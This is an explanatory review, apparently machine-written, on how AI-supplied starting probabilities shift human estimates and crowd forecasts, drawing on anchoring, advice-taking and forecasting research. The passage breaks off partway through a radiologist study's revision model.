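# How AI-supplied starting probabilities affect human judgments and crowd forecasts

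## What it means to revise a probability an AI has supplied

Forecasters, doctors and analysts increasingly start from a probability that an AI system has produced. This starting value, which a person may keep or change, is an AI default. Several older lines of research bear on the effects of AI defaults. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how seeing a number shifts people's later estimates toward it, and how people weigh advice from others. Statisticians have worked out when the average of many estimates is more accurate than the estimates that went into it.

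Suppose a port authority wants to know how likely a dockworkers' strike is before the end of the month. It asks fifty people, and each person's answer box already contains an AI's estimate of 30%, which they can submit or replace. Their answers average 40%, and the port authority adopts that as its forecast. If the same people would have averaged 50% with an empty box, the AI's number lowered the forecast by ten points. Whether this should concern the port authority depends on how good the 30% estimate was, and on whether anyone had information the AI lacked but didn't use it in their answer.

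### Anchor, advice, default

People's estimates can shift toward a number that carries no information. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, define an anchoring procedure as one that presents people with a salient but uninformative number before they make a numerical judgment. In the classic example, a wheel of fortune is spun just before people estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The spin is unrelated to the answer, so any effect it has on the estimates is bias. An AI's probability is usually informative, so a person who moves toward it may be right to do so. For informative numbers, anchoring has to mean giving the number more weight than its informativeness justifies.

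Unlike an arbitrary anchor, advice comes from a source that might know the answer, and the person is entitled to use it. The same number can be either. In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler presented the same information to some people as advice and to others as an arbitrary anchor.

A default also becomes the answer if the person does nothing. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), some veterinary radiologists saw an AI's estimate together with the X-ray, but the slider for their own estimate started at 0%, so they still had to enter a number themselves. Pre-annotation, the subject of *Bias in the Loop* (2025), is closer to a true default, since an AI fills in the labels and people check them. In the port authority's box, a 30% could come from someone who thought hard and agreed, someone who trusted the machine, or someone who wanted to finish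 quickly, and the record would look the same in each case.

Designers also choose the order of events. In a default-first procedure, people see the AI's number before they form or record an estimate of their own, as the fifty did. In an own-first procedure, they record their own estimate, then see the AI's number and may revise. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these procedures "AI-first" and "human-first", Fogliato and colleagues call them one-step and two-step workflows, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call them concurrent and sequential protocols. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a strict own-first design that hides the AI's output until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the evidence behind it and a level of confidence. It cautions that "an initial position is not ground truth". A person's own estimate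 may be worse than the AI's, and recording it may make it harder to give up.

### Four claims that travel together

Worries about AI defaults tend to arrive as a single chain of reasoning. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, set it out as a hypothesis to test: if AI assistants anchor many forecasters on much the same number, the forecasts lose their independence, and combining them becomes less valuable. Pulled apart, the worry contains four claims:

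- Answers shift toward the default.
- Answers become more alike (homogenization).
- People's private information drops out of their answers.
- The crowd average becomes less accurate.

Only the claim about the crowd average concerns accuracy, and it does not follow from the others.

Forecast accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with an event coded 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 40% forecast of a strike scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if the strike happens and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) uses as the naive baseline. A single outcome cannot show whether 40% was a good forecast, so the score means little without many questions. If events of a certain kind happen with frequency *q*,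 a forecast of *p* scores on average (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the squared distance between the forecast and the true frequency, and the second is the same whatever the forecast.

If the crowd average moves from 50% to 40%, as it did at the port, the expected score improves from 0.25 to 0.22 when strikes happen in 30% of such situations, but worsens to 0.28 when they happen in 60% of them. Whether the same shift toward the default improves the score depends on the quality of the default.

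Seeing an AI's probability can make people's answers more alike without changing the accuracy of their average. Suppose half the crowd would have answered 10% and the other half 50%, for an average of 30%. If everyone sees the AI's estimate of 30% and moves halfway toward it, the answers become 20% and 40%. The gap has halved, but the average is still 30%, so its Brier score is unchanged. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) treats a crowd's accuracy as depending on both how biased its judgments are and how far they fall short of independence. A crowd's judgments can become less varied and less biased at the same time.

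Private information is what one judge knows that the AI and the other judges do not, while shared information is what several judges, or a judge and the AI, draw on. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) models judges who all see the same public sample of *m* observations, some of whom also see a private sample of *l* observations. The best estimate for a judge who has both gives the private sample a weight of *l*/(*l* + *m*). If 30 public observations point to 30% and 10 private ones point to 70%, the private sample gets a weight of a quarter and the judge should say 40%. Someone who sees only the 40% can't tell how much each sample contributed. An AI default becomes shared information for everyone who sees it, and if the AI and a judge have read the same news report, moving toward the AI can mean counting that report twice.

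Suppose one of the fifty is married to a union official and knows that the union has quietly dropped its plans. With an empty box, she would have typed 5% and the other forty-nine would have averaged 60%, for a crowd average of 58.9%. With the default in place, all fifty leave the 30% alone. Her knowledge is not recorded, yet the crowd average is much closer to her 5%. Had she alone typed over the default, the average would have been 29.5%, only half a point lower. Averaging would have given her knowledge little weight in either case. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) gives the general reason: nobody can separate the private part of a forecast from the shared part, so any weight on the forecast falls on both, and an average gives the private part too little. The loss is more serious where many people each know something different, or where somebody reads the answers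 one by one, since a lone 5% would have prompted a phone call.

The worry is still reasonable. The condition that most often connects the four claims is error correlation, the degree to which judges are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Spiro calculates each forecaster's signed error on each question, the stated probability minus the outcome, and correlates these errors between forecasters. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but doesn't remove errors in the same direction, however large the crowd. If fifty people rely on one AI through a long series of questions, their probabilities will tend to be too high or too low on the same questions as the AI's.

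Two forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when their forecasts differ. If one forecaster's probability is always ten points higher than the other's, their errors correlate perfectly. So do the errors of two people who know nothing and answer 50% to every question, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Part of any error correlation can therefore reflect events that neither forecaster could have foreseen.

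### Measuring how far people move

In an own-first procedure the natural measure is the weight on advice, the share of the distance from a person's own estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final − own) / (advice − own)

A person who starts at 20%, sees an AI's 60% and ends at 40% has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the AI's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person kept their original estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the AI's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) connects the weight to what people believe about the adviser. If someone weights each estimate in proportion to how precise it seems, a weight of 0.5 on the AI's estimate means that it seems as precise as the person's own, and 0.75 means that it seems three times as precise.

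The ratio is undefined when the person's starting estimate equals the AI's, and when the two are close, small revisions change it greatly. Someone who starts at 58%, sees 60% from the AI and ends at 61% gets a weight of 1.5, while someone who instead ends at 57% gets −0.5. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stuck on Suggestions* that clipping can hide how strongly the AI influenced people. Averaging can also hide differences between people, since a mean weight of 0.5 could come from a crowd in which everyone moves halfway to the AI's estimate or one in which half the people copy it and the other half ignore it.

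In the default-first order, the weight can't be calculated because the person gives no estimate of their own to put into the formula. Suppose the AI's number was 60% and the final answer was 40%. If the person would otherwise have said 20%, the weight was 0.5. If they would have said 40% anyway, it was 0, and if 50%, it was −1, a move away from the AI. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) similarly notes that some people whose answers end up close to a model's prediction moved toward it, while others started close to it. Raees and Papangelis explain that most measures of appropriate reliance on AI need an initial human decision for this reason.

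Asking people for their own number before they see the default makes the procedure own-first instead of default-first, and the number they wrote down will influence the next one. Choplin and Tawney (2010), in *Mathematically Modeling Anchoring Effects*, suggest a way around this. People first make a mark on a drawing instead of giving a number. A control group that never sees the anchor both makes the mark and gives a numerical estimate, which lets the researcher translate marks into the numbers people would have given.

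The more common solution is to compare two groups given different starting numbers. The anchoring index, which goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, divides the difference between the groups' mean answers by the difference between their starting numbers. If one group gets a default of 20% and averages 30%, and the other gets 60% and averages 46%, the index is (46 − 30) / (60 − 20) = 0.4.

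Random assignment replaces each person's own estimate here, because it makes the two groups alike, on average, in what they would have said unaided. If everyone's answer is a weighted average of their unaided estimate and the default, and everyone gives the default the same weight, the unaided part cancels in the subtraction and the index equals that weight. Under those assumptions, the example implies an unaided average of about 37%. But the index describes groups, so it can't show which people moved. It also needs a second starting number, so at least one group must work from a number that is not the AI's real estimate. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* gives the formula for a variant that avoids this by using an unaided control group. In the port example, if the mean is 40% with the 30% default and 50% without it, the variant gives (40 − 50)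 / (30 − 50) = 0.5.

The choice between means and medians matters more for defaults than for other anchors. The original formula for the anchoring index uses medians, as *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) restates it. If 60% of each group leave the default untouched and the rest ignore it, each group's median is the default, so the index is 1, whereas using means would give 0.6.

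### Where the disagreement lies

The anchoring index and the weight on advice both measure a person's total movement toward the AI's probability, whether or not the movement is justified, so neither isolates anchoring. For example, a weight of 0.4 would be right if the AI were two-thirds as precise as the person and worked from separate evidence. The same weight would be too high if the AI were less precise than that, and too low if it were more precise.

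People can draw different conclusions from the same fifty answers. Some hold that the AI's number anchors people, pulling their answers closer to it and to one another than its quality warrants. Others think people cling to their own estimates and use the AI too little. Another view is that moving toward the AI is learning, a sensible response to good evidence. Some would rather not depend on how people revise, so they would collect the human and AI judgments separately and combine them afterwards.

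## The case that an AI's starting number pulls people together

People who expect an AI's starting number to pull answers together can point to fifty years of experiments in which irrelevant numbers changed people's answers. They reason that if the spin of a wheel can move an estimate, a probability from a capable AI should move it at least as far. Psychologists give different numbers to different groups, but an AI usually gives everyone the same one, so people who would have disagreed all move toward a common point.

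### Numbers that should not have mattered

In the wheel-of-fortune experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65, for an anchoring index of 0.36. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

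Jacowitz and Kahneman replaced the wheel with anchors that were extreme but believable. They gave each of 156 Berkeley students one of three questionnaires about fifteen quantities. One group estimated the quantities without anchors, and the 15th and 85th percentiles of its answers became the low and high anchors for the other groups. For one length, the median estimate was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 miles after the low anchor and 1,500 miles after the high one. Jacowitz and Kahneman also converted each anchored answer to a percentile of the unanchored answers, so that they could pool questions asked in different units.

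The effect has replicated well. In the Many Labs project, psychologists around the world repeated thirteen well-known experiments, including four estimation problems of this kind given to about 5,000 people. The anchors again shifted estimates, though the raw gaps between groups were smaller than in 1995. Results are less consistent when people can see that a number has nothing to do with the question. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis in 2012, and Ioannidis and Offerman in 2020, rolled dice to produce anchors and found no effect on the prices at which people would sell goods. That limit offers little reassurance about AI defaults, because a default is a proposed answer to the question the person faces.

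In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous describes studies, first published in 1989, that asked about something people cared about, the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The studies surveyed more than 2,000 respondents between January 1985 and May 1987. Some respondents first said whether the chance was greater or less than 1%. Others compared it with 90%, or in one version 99%, and a third group saw no number. Everyone then gave a best estimate. Compared with the group that saw no number, people gave lower estimates after the 1% and higher ones after the 90% or 99%. Neither familiarity with nuclear issues nor concern about them seemed to make a difference. Of the classic experiments, these come closest to forecasting with an AI default, because they asked for the probability of a future event that nobody could look up.

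Starting numbers can sway professionals too. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) mailed family physicians in Iowa the case of a breathless woman who might have a pulmonary embolism, which can be lethal and is hard to diagnose. Doctors who first considered whether the chance was above or below 1% put it at 23% on average, and those who first considered 90% put it at 53%. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports that judges gave sentences almost eight months longer when a computer science student in the role of prosecutor demanded 34 months rather than 12.

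The anchoring index is 0.34 for the doctors and about 0.36 for the judges, close to the wheel's 0.36. The closeness is partly luck, because the index was 0.24 when Brewer and colleagues used the same two anchors to ask HIV-positive patients about the risk of infection from a broken condom. Still, a quarter to a third of the distance between the anchors is a reasonable estimate of how far a number with no evidence behind it can shift people's answers.

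A number with some evidence behind it can have a larger effect. Plous recounts an experiment by Northcraft and Neale in which estate agents toured a house in Tucson that had been officially appraised at $135,000. Every agent received the same ten-page packet except for the listing price. Agents who saw a price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, and agents who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754, an index of 0.49. Nearly all of the difference came from the lowest listing price, and raising the price from $129,900 to $149,900 added less than $2,000 to the average valuation. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their three main considerations, so asking reviewers whether an AI's number influenced them may reveal little.

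### Three explanations

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as adjustment that stops too early. A person starts at the number, decides it is too high or too low, and moves away from it until reaching a value that seems acceptable. An uncertain person finds a range of values acceptable and stops at the edge nearest the starting number. If the default is 30%, someone who would have said 50% unprompted, and finds anything from 40% to 60% plausible, stops at 40%. Someone who would have said 12%, and finds 5% to 20% plausible, stops at 20%. Their disagreement shrinks from 38 points to 20. A third person, who finds anything from 20% to 70% plausible, stays at 30%, so on this account a default has the most influence on people who are least certain.

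If people adjust from an anchor only until they reach the near edge of the range they find plausible, that would explain why absurd anchors work. Plous describes how Quattrone's research team asked people whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and found such anchors as effective as plausible ones. Making an already implausible number more extreme would change nothing, because people would still stop at the same edge. A wildly wrong AI default could therefore bias estimates as much as a moderately wrong one, unless people recognised the error and dismissed the number.

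Early stopping can also distort a forecast when the starting number is correct. Tversky and Kahneman report that people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag of 90% red marbles to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag of 50% red marbles. The seven draws have a 48% chance of success, compared with 50% for the single draw. People seem to start from the 90% and not adjust down far enough. Similarly, if an AI gave an accurate 90% for each of seven steps in a plan, reviewers could end up too confident in the whole plan.

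If people stop adjusting too early, more effort should move them further from the anchor. Experiments with incentives don't support this. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, asked students to estimate the number of physicians in the local phone book and offered dinner for two to whoever came closest. The prize did not reduce the anchor's effect, though it made people think the anchor had influenced them less than it had influenced others.

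Selective recall explains that failure better. To decide whether 30% is too high or too low, a person briefly treats it as a possible answer and searches memory for facts that would make it right. Asked about the dockworkers' strike with a default of 30%, she might recall that talks have resumed and that the union's funds are thin, whereas with a default of 80% she might recall the insulting pay offer. Even if she rejects the number, those facts remain easier to recall, and she builds her own estimate from them. Trying harder doesn't correct this, because she reasons more carefully but from the same one-sided set of facts.

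This would be worse for the port authority than early stopping, because people's reasons would become more alike along with their numbers. People could leave out private information simply because it never came to mind. Asking them to justify their estimates wouldn't help much, because they would draw on the same facts. Brewer and colleagues told half of their doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their responses, and asked them to justify their answers in writing. These doctors averaged 21% after the low anchor and 54% after the high one, while the other doctors averaged 24% and 53%. The two sets of results are hard to tell apart, though only about half as many doctors returned the version with the review.

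If anchors work through selective recall, knowledge should help when people can remember the answer, because they don't need to search for supporting facts. Wilson and colleagues found that students who felt they knew how many countries belonged to the United Nations ignored an arbitrary anchor. Forecasters rarely have an answer to remember, and expertise only gives them more facts to recall. A better remedy might be to make the search less one-sided. Plous recommends imagining an equally extreme number at the other end of the scale before answering.

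Selective recall doesn't easily explain another of Brewer and colleagues' results. They also asked the doctors to choose a next step, from waiting to hospitalisation. Doctors who gave higher probabilities generally chose more aggressive treatment. Yet the two anchor groups, whose estimates differed by 30 points, chose equally aggressive treatment. If the high anchor had convinced doctors that the patient was in more danger, they should have treated her more aggressively.

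Brewer and colleagues suspect that anchors also distort the response scale. After someone considers 90%, small differences near the top of the scale are easy to appreciate, while values near the bottom seem alike. More of the scale then seems to lie near the anchor, so an answer is more likely to end up there. But 50% also feels lower after thinking about 90%, and so prompts less action. Selective recall and scale distortion would then both push the estimate toward the anchor, but their opposite effects on treatment would cancel out. The journal's editor offered a simpler explanation, in which anchors don't affect treatment at all and some unmeasured trait, such as a tendency to worry, accounts for the rest of the pattern.

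If scale distortion is the main cause, people who start from the same AI default will write down similar numbers but still hold different beliefs. This matters more when someone averages the numbers than when each person acts on their own judgment of a case, as a doctor does. Incentives and medical or political expertise should not help much, because the problem is translating a belief into a number, but practice in expressing beliefs as probabilities might help.

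On any of these accounts, people can't observe how far the number has moved them, which may be why warnings do so little. In another experiment with the phone book, Wilson and colleagues warned students that a number in their heads could affect their answers and asked them to prevent this. Students who saw no anchor gave a mean estimate of 219 physicians. Groups that saw a large number, after a correct warning that it would raise their estimates, still gave means between 487 and 539. When the warning wrongly said that large numbers lower estimates, the mean was 641, so people did try to correct for the effect they were told about. Another group, warned only after answering, could revise their estimates. They lowered them from a mean of 745, but not nearly enough. Even the students who said the anchor had not affected them averaged 365.

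Wilson and colleagues excluded students who claimed to know much about the number of physicians, so their finding that warnings and prizes failed applies to people with little relevant information. Forecasters are in the same position on many questions, especially those about rare events.

### How movable small probabilities are

The way a question asks for a probability can change the answer even when nobody suggests a number. Tversky and Kahneman had one group name values for uncertain quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, that they considered 90% likely to be too high or 90% likely to be too low. A second group saw these values and gave the odds. Odds consistent with the first group's answers would have been 9 to 1, but the second group's median was 3 to 1, or 75%.

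The discrepancy can be enormous for very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about threats to humanity. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

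The follow-up survey replaced percentages with odds and also supplied ten reference probabilities, some of them tiny, that could have acted as anchors. It therefore can't show how much of the drop came from each change. It also can't show how experienced forecasters would respond to the "1 in X" format, since only the public used it. In the percentage format, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments) gave a median of 1% for extinction, and specialists in the risks gave 6%. That gap is small compared with how much the new question format changed the public's answer.

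Most people have no settled number for the probability of human extinction. Many would probably find an AI default of either 3% or one in a million reasonable. If everyone sees the same default, their answers could agree closely without reflecting much knowledge of the risk.

### Estimates from an algorithm

These findings would matter less if people treated an AI's estimate differently from an experimenter's number. Rosbach and colleagues tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated again with the help of an AI whose estimates were accurate for about half the images and substantially wrong for the rest. The researchers modeled each expert's AI-assisted estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (0.44).

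For half of the images in each round, the experts had only ten seconds. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it), the time limit raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48, as one would expect if people need time to move away from a number. Rastogi and colleagues had found something similar when people predicted students' performance with an AI's help. Experts with more than fifteen years in the field relied on the AI about 0.18 less than those with under five, other things being equal, but it still influenced their answers.

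The AI reduced the experts' error on average, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown. But tumor percentages matter most around a threshold of 25%, the minimum for a common type of genetic test, and the AI was less helpful there. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert who had disagreed with the AI about which side of the threshold an image fell on switched to the AI's side. Those switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38 new ones.

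Rosbach and colleagues describe the AI's entire weight as anchoring, although following good advice is arguably not a bias. The weight may also overstate the AI's influence, because no group of experts estimated the images twice without the AI. An expert who badly misjudged an image the first time would probably have come closer to the truth on a second look anyway, and therefore closer to an AI that was often right. This could account for part of the 0.44.

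Even so, weights of this size should bring people's estimates closer together. If everyone gives the AI's estimate the same weight, the gap between any two people's estimates shrinks by that proportion. With a weight of 0.44, two experts who were 20 points apart end up about 11 points apart.

Convergence is less certain when people give the AI's number different weights. If fifty people would all have said 50%, and half of them adopt a default of 30% while the other half ignore it, the default has created a disagreement. Testing whether an algorithm's estimates make people's judgments more alike in practice therefore requires data on several people judging the same cases.

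Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) collected such data in *(De)Noise*. They had 643 people estimate the prices of the same 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates. One group reviewed them without help, while another also saw predictions from a statistical model trained on actual prices. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from the average estimate for that apartment. Reviewing without help reduced this distance by only about $2,300, while reviewing with the model's predictions reduced it by $122,188. Both groups reviewed their estimates, so reviewing alone can't explain the difference, though it might in the case of the pathologists.

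The estimates also became more accurate. Average error fell by $104,863 with the model's predictions, compared with about $7,600 without them. People had tended to guess too low, and the model was good, with an average error of $143,200 on apartments it had not seen before. The experiment is strong evidence that algorithmic advice makes people's answers more alike, but no evidence that this makes the answers worse. Participants estimated prices before seeing the model's predictions, and they had practised on just ten apartments. People forecasting events they know something about might converge less, and people who see the AI's number before forming their own view might converge more.

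Agreement also rose among people who never saw an algorithm's number. Two other groups reviewed pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from how another model predicted most people would rank them. Their estimates moved about $26,000 closer to the average, and being told why they were seeing those pairs made no significant difference. An AI can evidently bring people closer together just by choosing which answers they should reconsider, though in this experiment the effect was about a fifth as large as that of showing them a number.

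Research on creative work points in the same direction. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of studies from several fields, concludes that AI improves individuals' creative performance but reduces the diversity of what people produce collectively. This is weak evidence about probabilities. Variety helps a group looking for ideas because it can pick the best and discard the rest. People estimating the chance of a strike don't need variety for that purpose, and they may agree because they are all close to the truth. The finding is more relevant to the reasons behind a forecast. If an AI suggests the same three ways a strike could start to fifty forecasters, they may all miss a fourth.

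## The case that people use the AI's number too little

Psychologists who study advice usually worry that people use it too little. In their experiments, people who see someone else's estimate move toward it, but often not far enough to get its full benefit. If people treat an AI's probability the same way, the port authority's fifty respondents are more likely to underuse a good forecast than to copy a bad one.

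### Favouring one's own estimate

The standard test is the judge-advisor experiment. One person, the judge, estimates a quantity such as the distance between two cities, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The advisor can be another participant, a supposed expert or an algorithm. Researchers calculate the weight on advice from the two estimates and the final answer.

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, and Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people favour their own estimates over advice. Participants in such experiments typically give advice a mean weight of 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from 17,296 participants and found a weight of 0.39.

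Whether 0.39 is too low depends on the adviser. If the judge and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5, which Bailey and colleagues use as their benchmark. Suppose each has a mean squared error of 1. A judge who gives the advice a weight of *w* then has an expected squared error of (1 − *w*)² + *w*². This is 1 for a judge who ignores the advice, 0.50 at the best weight, and 0.52 at 0.39, so the typical judge gets nearly all the benefit of the advice.

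Discounting advice adds much more error when the adviser is better than the judge. If the adviser's mean squared error is a third of the judge's, the best weight on the advice is 0.75, which gives an expected error of 0.25. A weight of 0.39 gives an expected error of 0.42, about 70% more. People give only somewhat more weight to advisers who seem better. In the meta-analysis, they gave a weight of 0.32 to advisers whose descriptions suggested poor advice, 0.37 to those with neutral descriptions and 0.48 to those who sounded good. At those weights, people could lose much of the benefit of an AI that forecasts far better than they do.

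Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that judges sometimes average their own estimate with the adviser's and sometimes choose one of the two. If every judge gives an equally accurate adviser a weight of 0.39, their expected error is 0.52. If 39% of judges adopt the adviser's number and the rest keep their own, the mean weight is still 0.39. But unless these judges can tell which estimate is better, their expected error is 1, the same as without advice.

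The true average may be lower than 0.39. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the published record, and clipping negative weights to zero also raises the mean. But people may discount advice less when forecasting. When they had no sign of whether the adviser was good or bad, they gave the advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. Estimating the chance of a strike is closer to the second kind.

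### Why people discount advice

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists several explanations, one of which is that people anchor on their own estimates. They start from the number they have just given and don't adjust far enough toward the advice. Anchoring can therefore cause people to use an AI's number too much or too little, depending on whether they see it before or after making their own estimate.

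Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. For example, someone might put the chance of a strike at 20% because talks have resumed, but see only "60%" from the adviser. If this is right, people should give more weight to an AI's probability when the AI explains it. Yaniv and Kleinberger also suggested that people fear bad advice more than they value good advice, and so treat an unknown adviser much like a poor one. In the meta-analysis, people gave neutral advisers a weight of 0.37 and poor ones 0.32, which fits this fairly well, although the difference was statistically significant in one analysis.

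Another explanation, from *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, is that people discount advice because they are confident in their initial answer and have little trust in the advice. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* points out that people sometimes give their prior beliefs too little weight when they revise a probability after new evidence. They consistently give those beliefs too much weight only in studies of advice, which suggests that they are wary of what others tell them.

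Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested whether people discount advice because they don't know how good it is. Their 89 participants watched moving dots for half a second, marked which way they thought the dots were moving, and said how confident they were. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. Each participant worked with seven advisers, whose behaviour the researchers based on the participant's own. For example, one adviser was 20 points more accurate than the participant, and another was 20 points less.

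The advisers were about as accurate as the participants on average, so the mean weight should have been about 0.5, but it was 0.36. In a second experiment, people saw figures for their own accuracy and the adviser's before each round of trials, and the mean weight was 0.35. Not knowing how good the adviser was therefore can't be the main reason the weight was low. People also didn't think they were better than the advisers. In the first experiment, they estimated their own accuracy at 55% and the advisers' at 56%.

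These results also weaken the idea that people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, since people have little reasoning behind a judgment of something they saw for half a second. However, people feel their own confidence directly and only read the adviser's. Compared with an ideal reasoner, they underused the adviser's confidence about seven times as much as their own. Anchoring on their own estimates remains a possible cause, because everyone had marked an answer before seeing the advice.

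Discounting advice lost people the most accuracy when the adviser was best. In the first experiment, the more accurate adviser raised people's accuracy by 16 points, but they were still 6 points below the adviser and 12 below what an ideal reasoner would have achieved. People also gave more weight to advisers who were more confident on average, even when those advisers were no more accurate.

### When the adviser is an algorithm

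People may treat an algorithm's advice differently from a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecast better than they did. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. People can change an AI default, so they may accept it more readily than a number they can't adjust.

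Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is consistent with the research on discounting, because people can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own judgment to both.

More recent experiments show a smaller gap between the weight people give to AI advice and to human advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 people on a university course played a forecasting game in which they acted as city managers and predicted quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. On average, they gave weights of 0.38 and 0.41 to two AI advisers and 0.44 to a human expert. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand, so the advisers differed mainly in how they were described.

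People look more receptive to advice when the same data are analyzed differently. When the researchers instead fitted one weight to all the answers about each source, the weights were 0.65 and 0.55 for the AI advisers and 0.55 for the human. This method gives more influence to revisions where the advice was far from the person's first estimate. The higher weights therefore suggest that people moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when they disagreed with it most, which is also when the advice matters most.

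People can also underuse an AI by not looking at its answer. In some rounds of the game, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see one AI's advice. They got the advice in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and 25% when it had ten, and 20 of the 69 participants never got it. An AI default removes this obstacle by showing everyone the number.

But showing the advice every time may make people pay less attention to it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 people online for the probability that criminal defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. People first gave their own probability. When they then always saw an algorithm's probability, its measured influence was 0.32. When they saw it only if another model predicted that it would help, its influence was 0.81. When they saw it at random, its influence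 was still 0.77, so good timing can't explain most of the difference.

In this experiment, people clearly used the algorithm too little. Their Brier score without advice was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Seeing the algorithm's probability every time improved the score to 0.230, but copying it would have given them about 0.198. The score was 0.219 with selective advice and 0.245 with advice at random times, so the random advice's greater influence when shown did not make up for the questions without advice.

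### The radiologists who gained nothing

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how professionals use an AI's probabilities when they also have information the AI lacks. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays of past Stanford patients. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, received only the X-ray.

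Radiologists gave the probability of each condition on a continuous slider with six labelled ranges, from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". They also said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covered two broad conditions, one affecting the lungs and the other affecting the heart and the centre of the chest. All the radiologists saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

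Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists for probabilities and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with those specialists.

The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists saw each patient once. In the second, the 33 radiologists in Vietnam assessed every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between viewings. In the third, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then assessed them again with it.

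The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists also had useful information of their own, since seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved their answers about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not significantly improve their accuracy on average.

The AI improved some of the radiologists' answers and worsened others, and these effects cancelled out on average. It helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologists would have been unsure on their own. It made their answers worse when its probability was in the middle of the scale, and when they would have been confident on their own that the condition was absent.

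To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists revise their probabilities. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

final log-odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (own log-odds)

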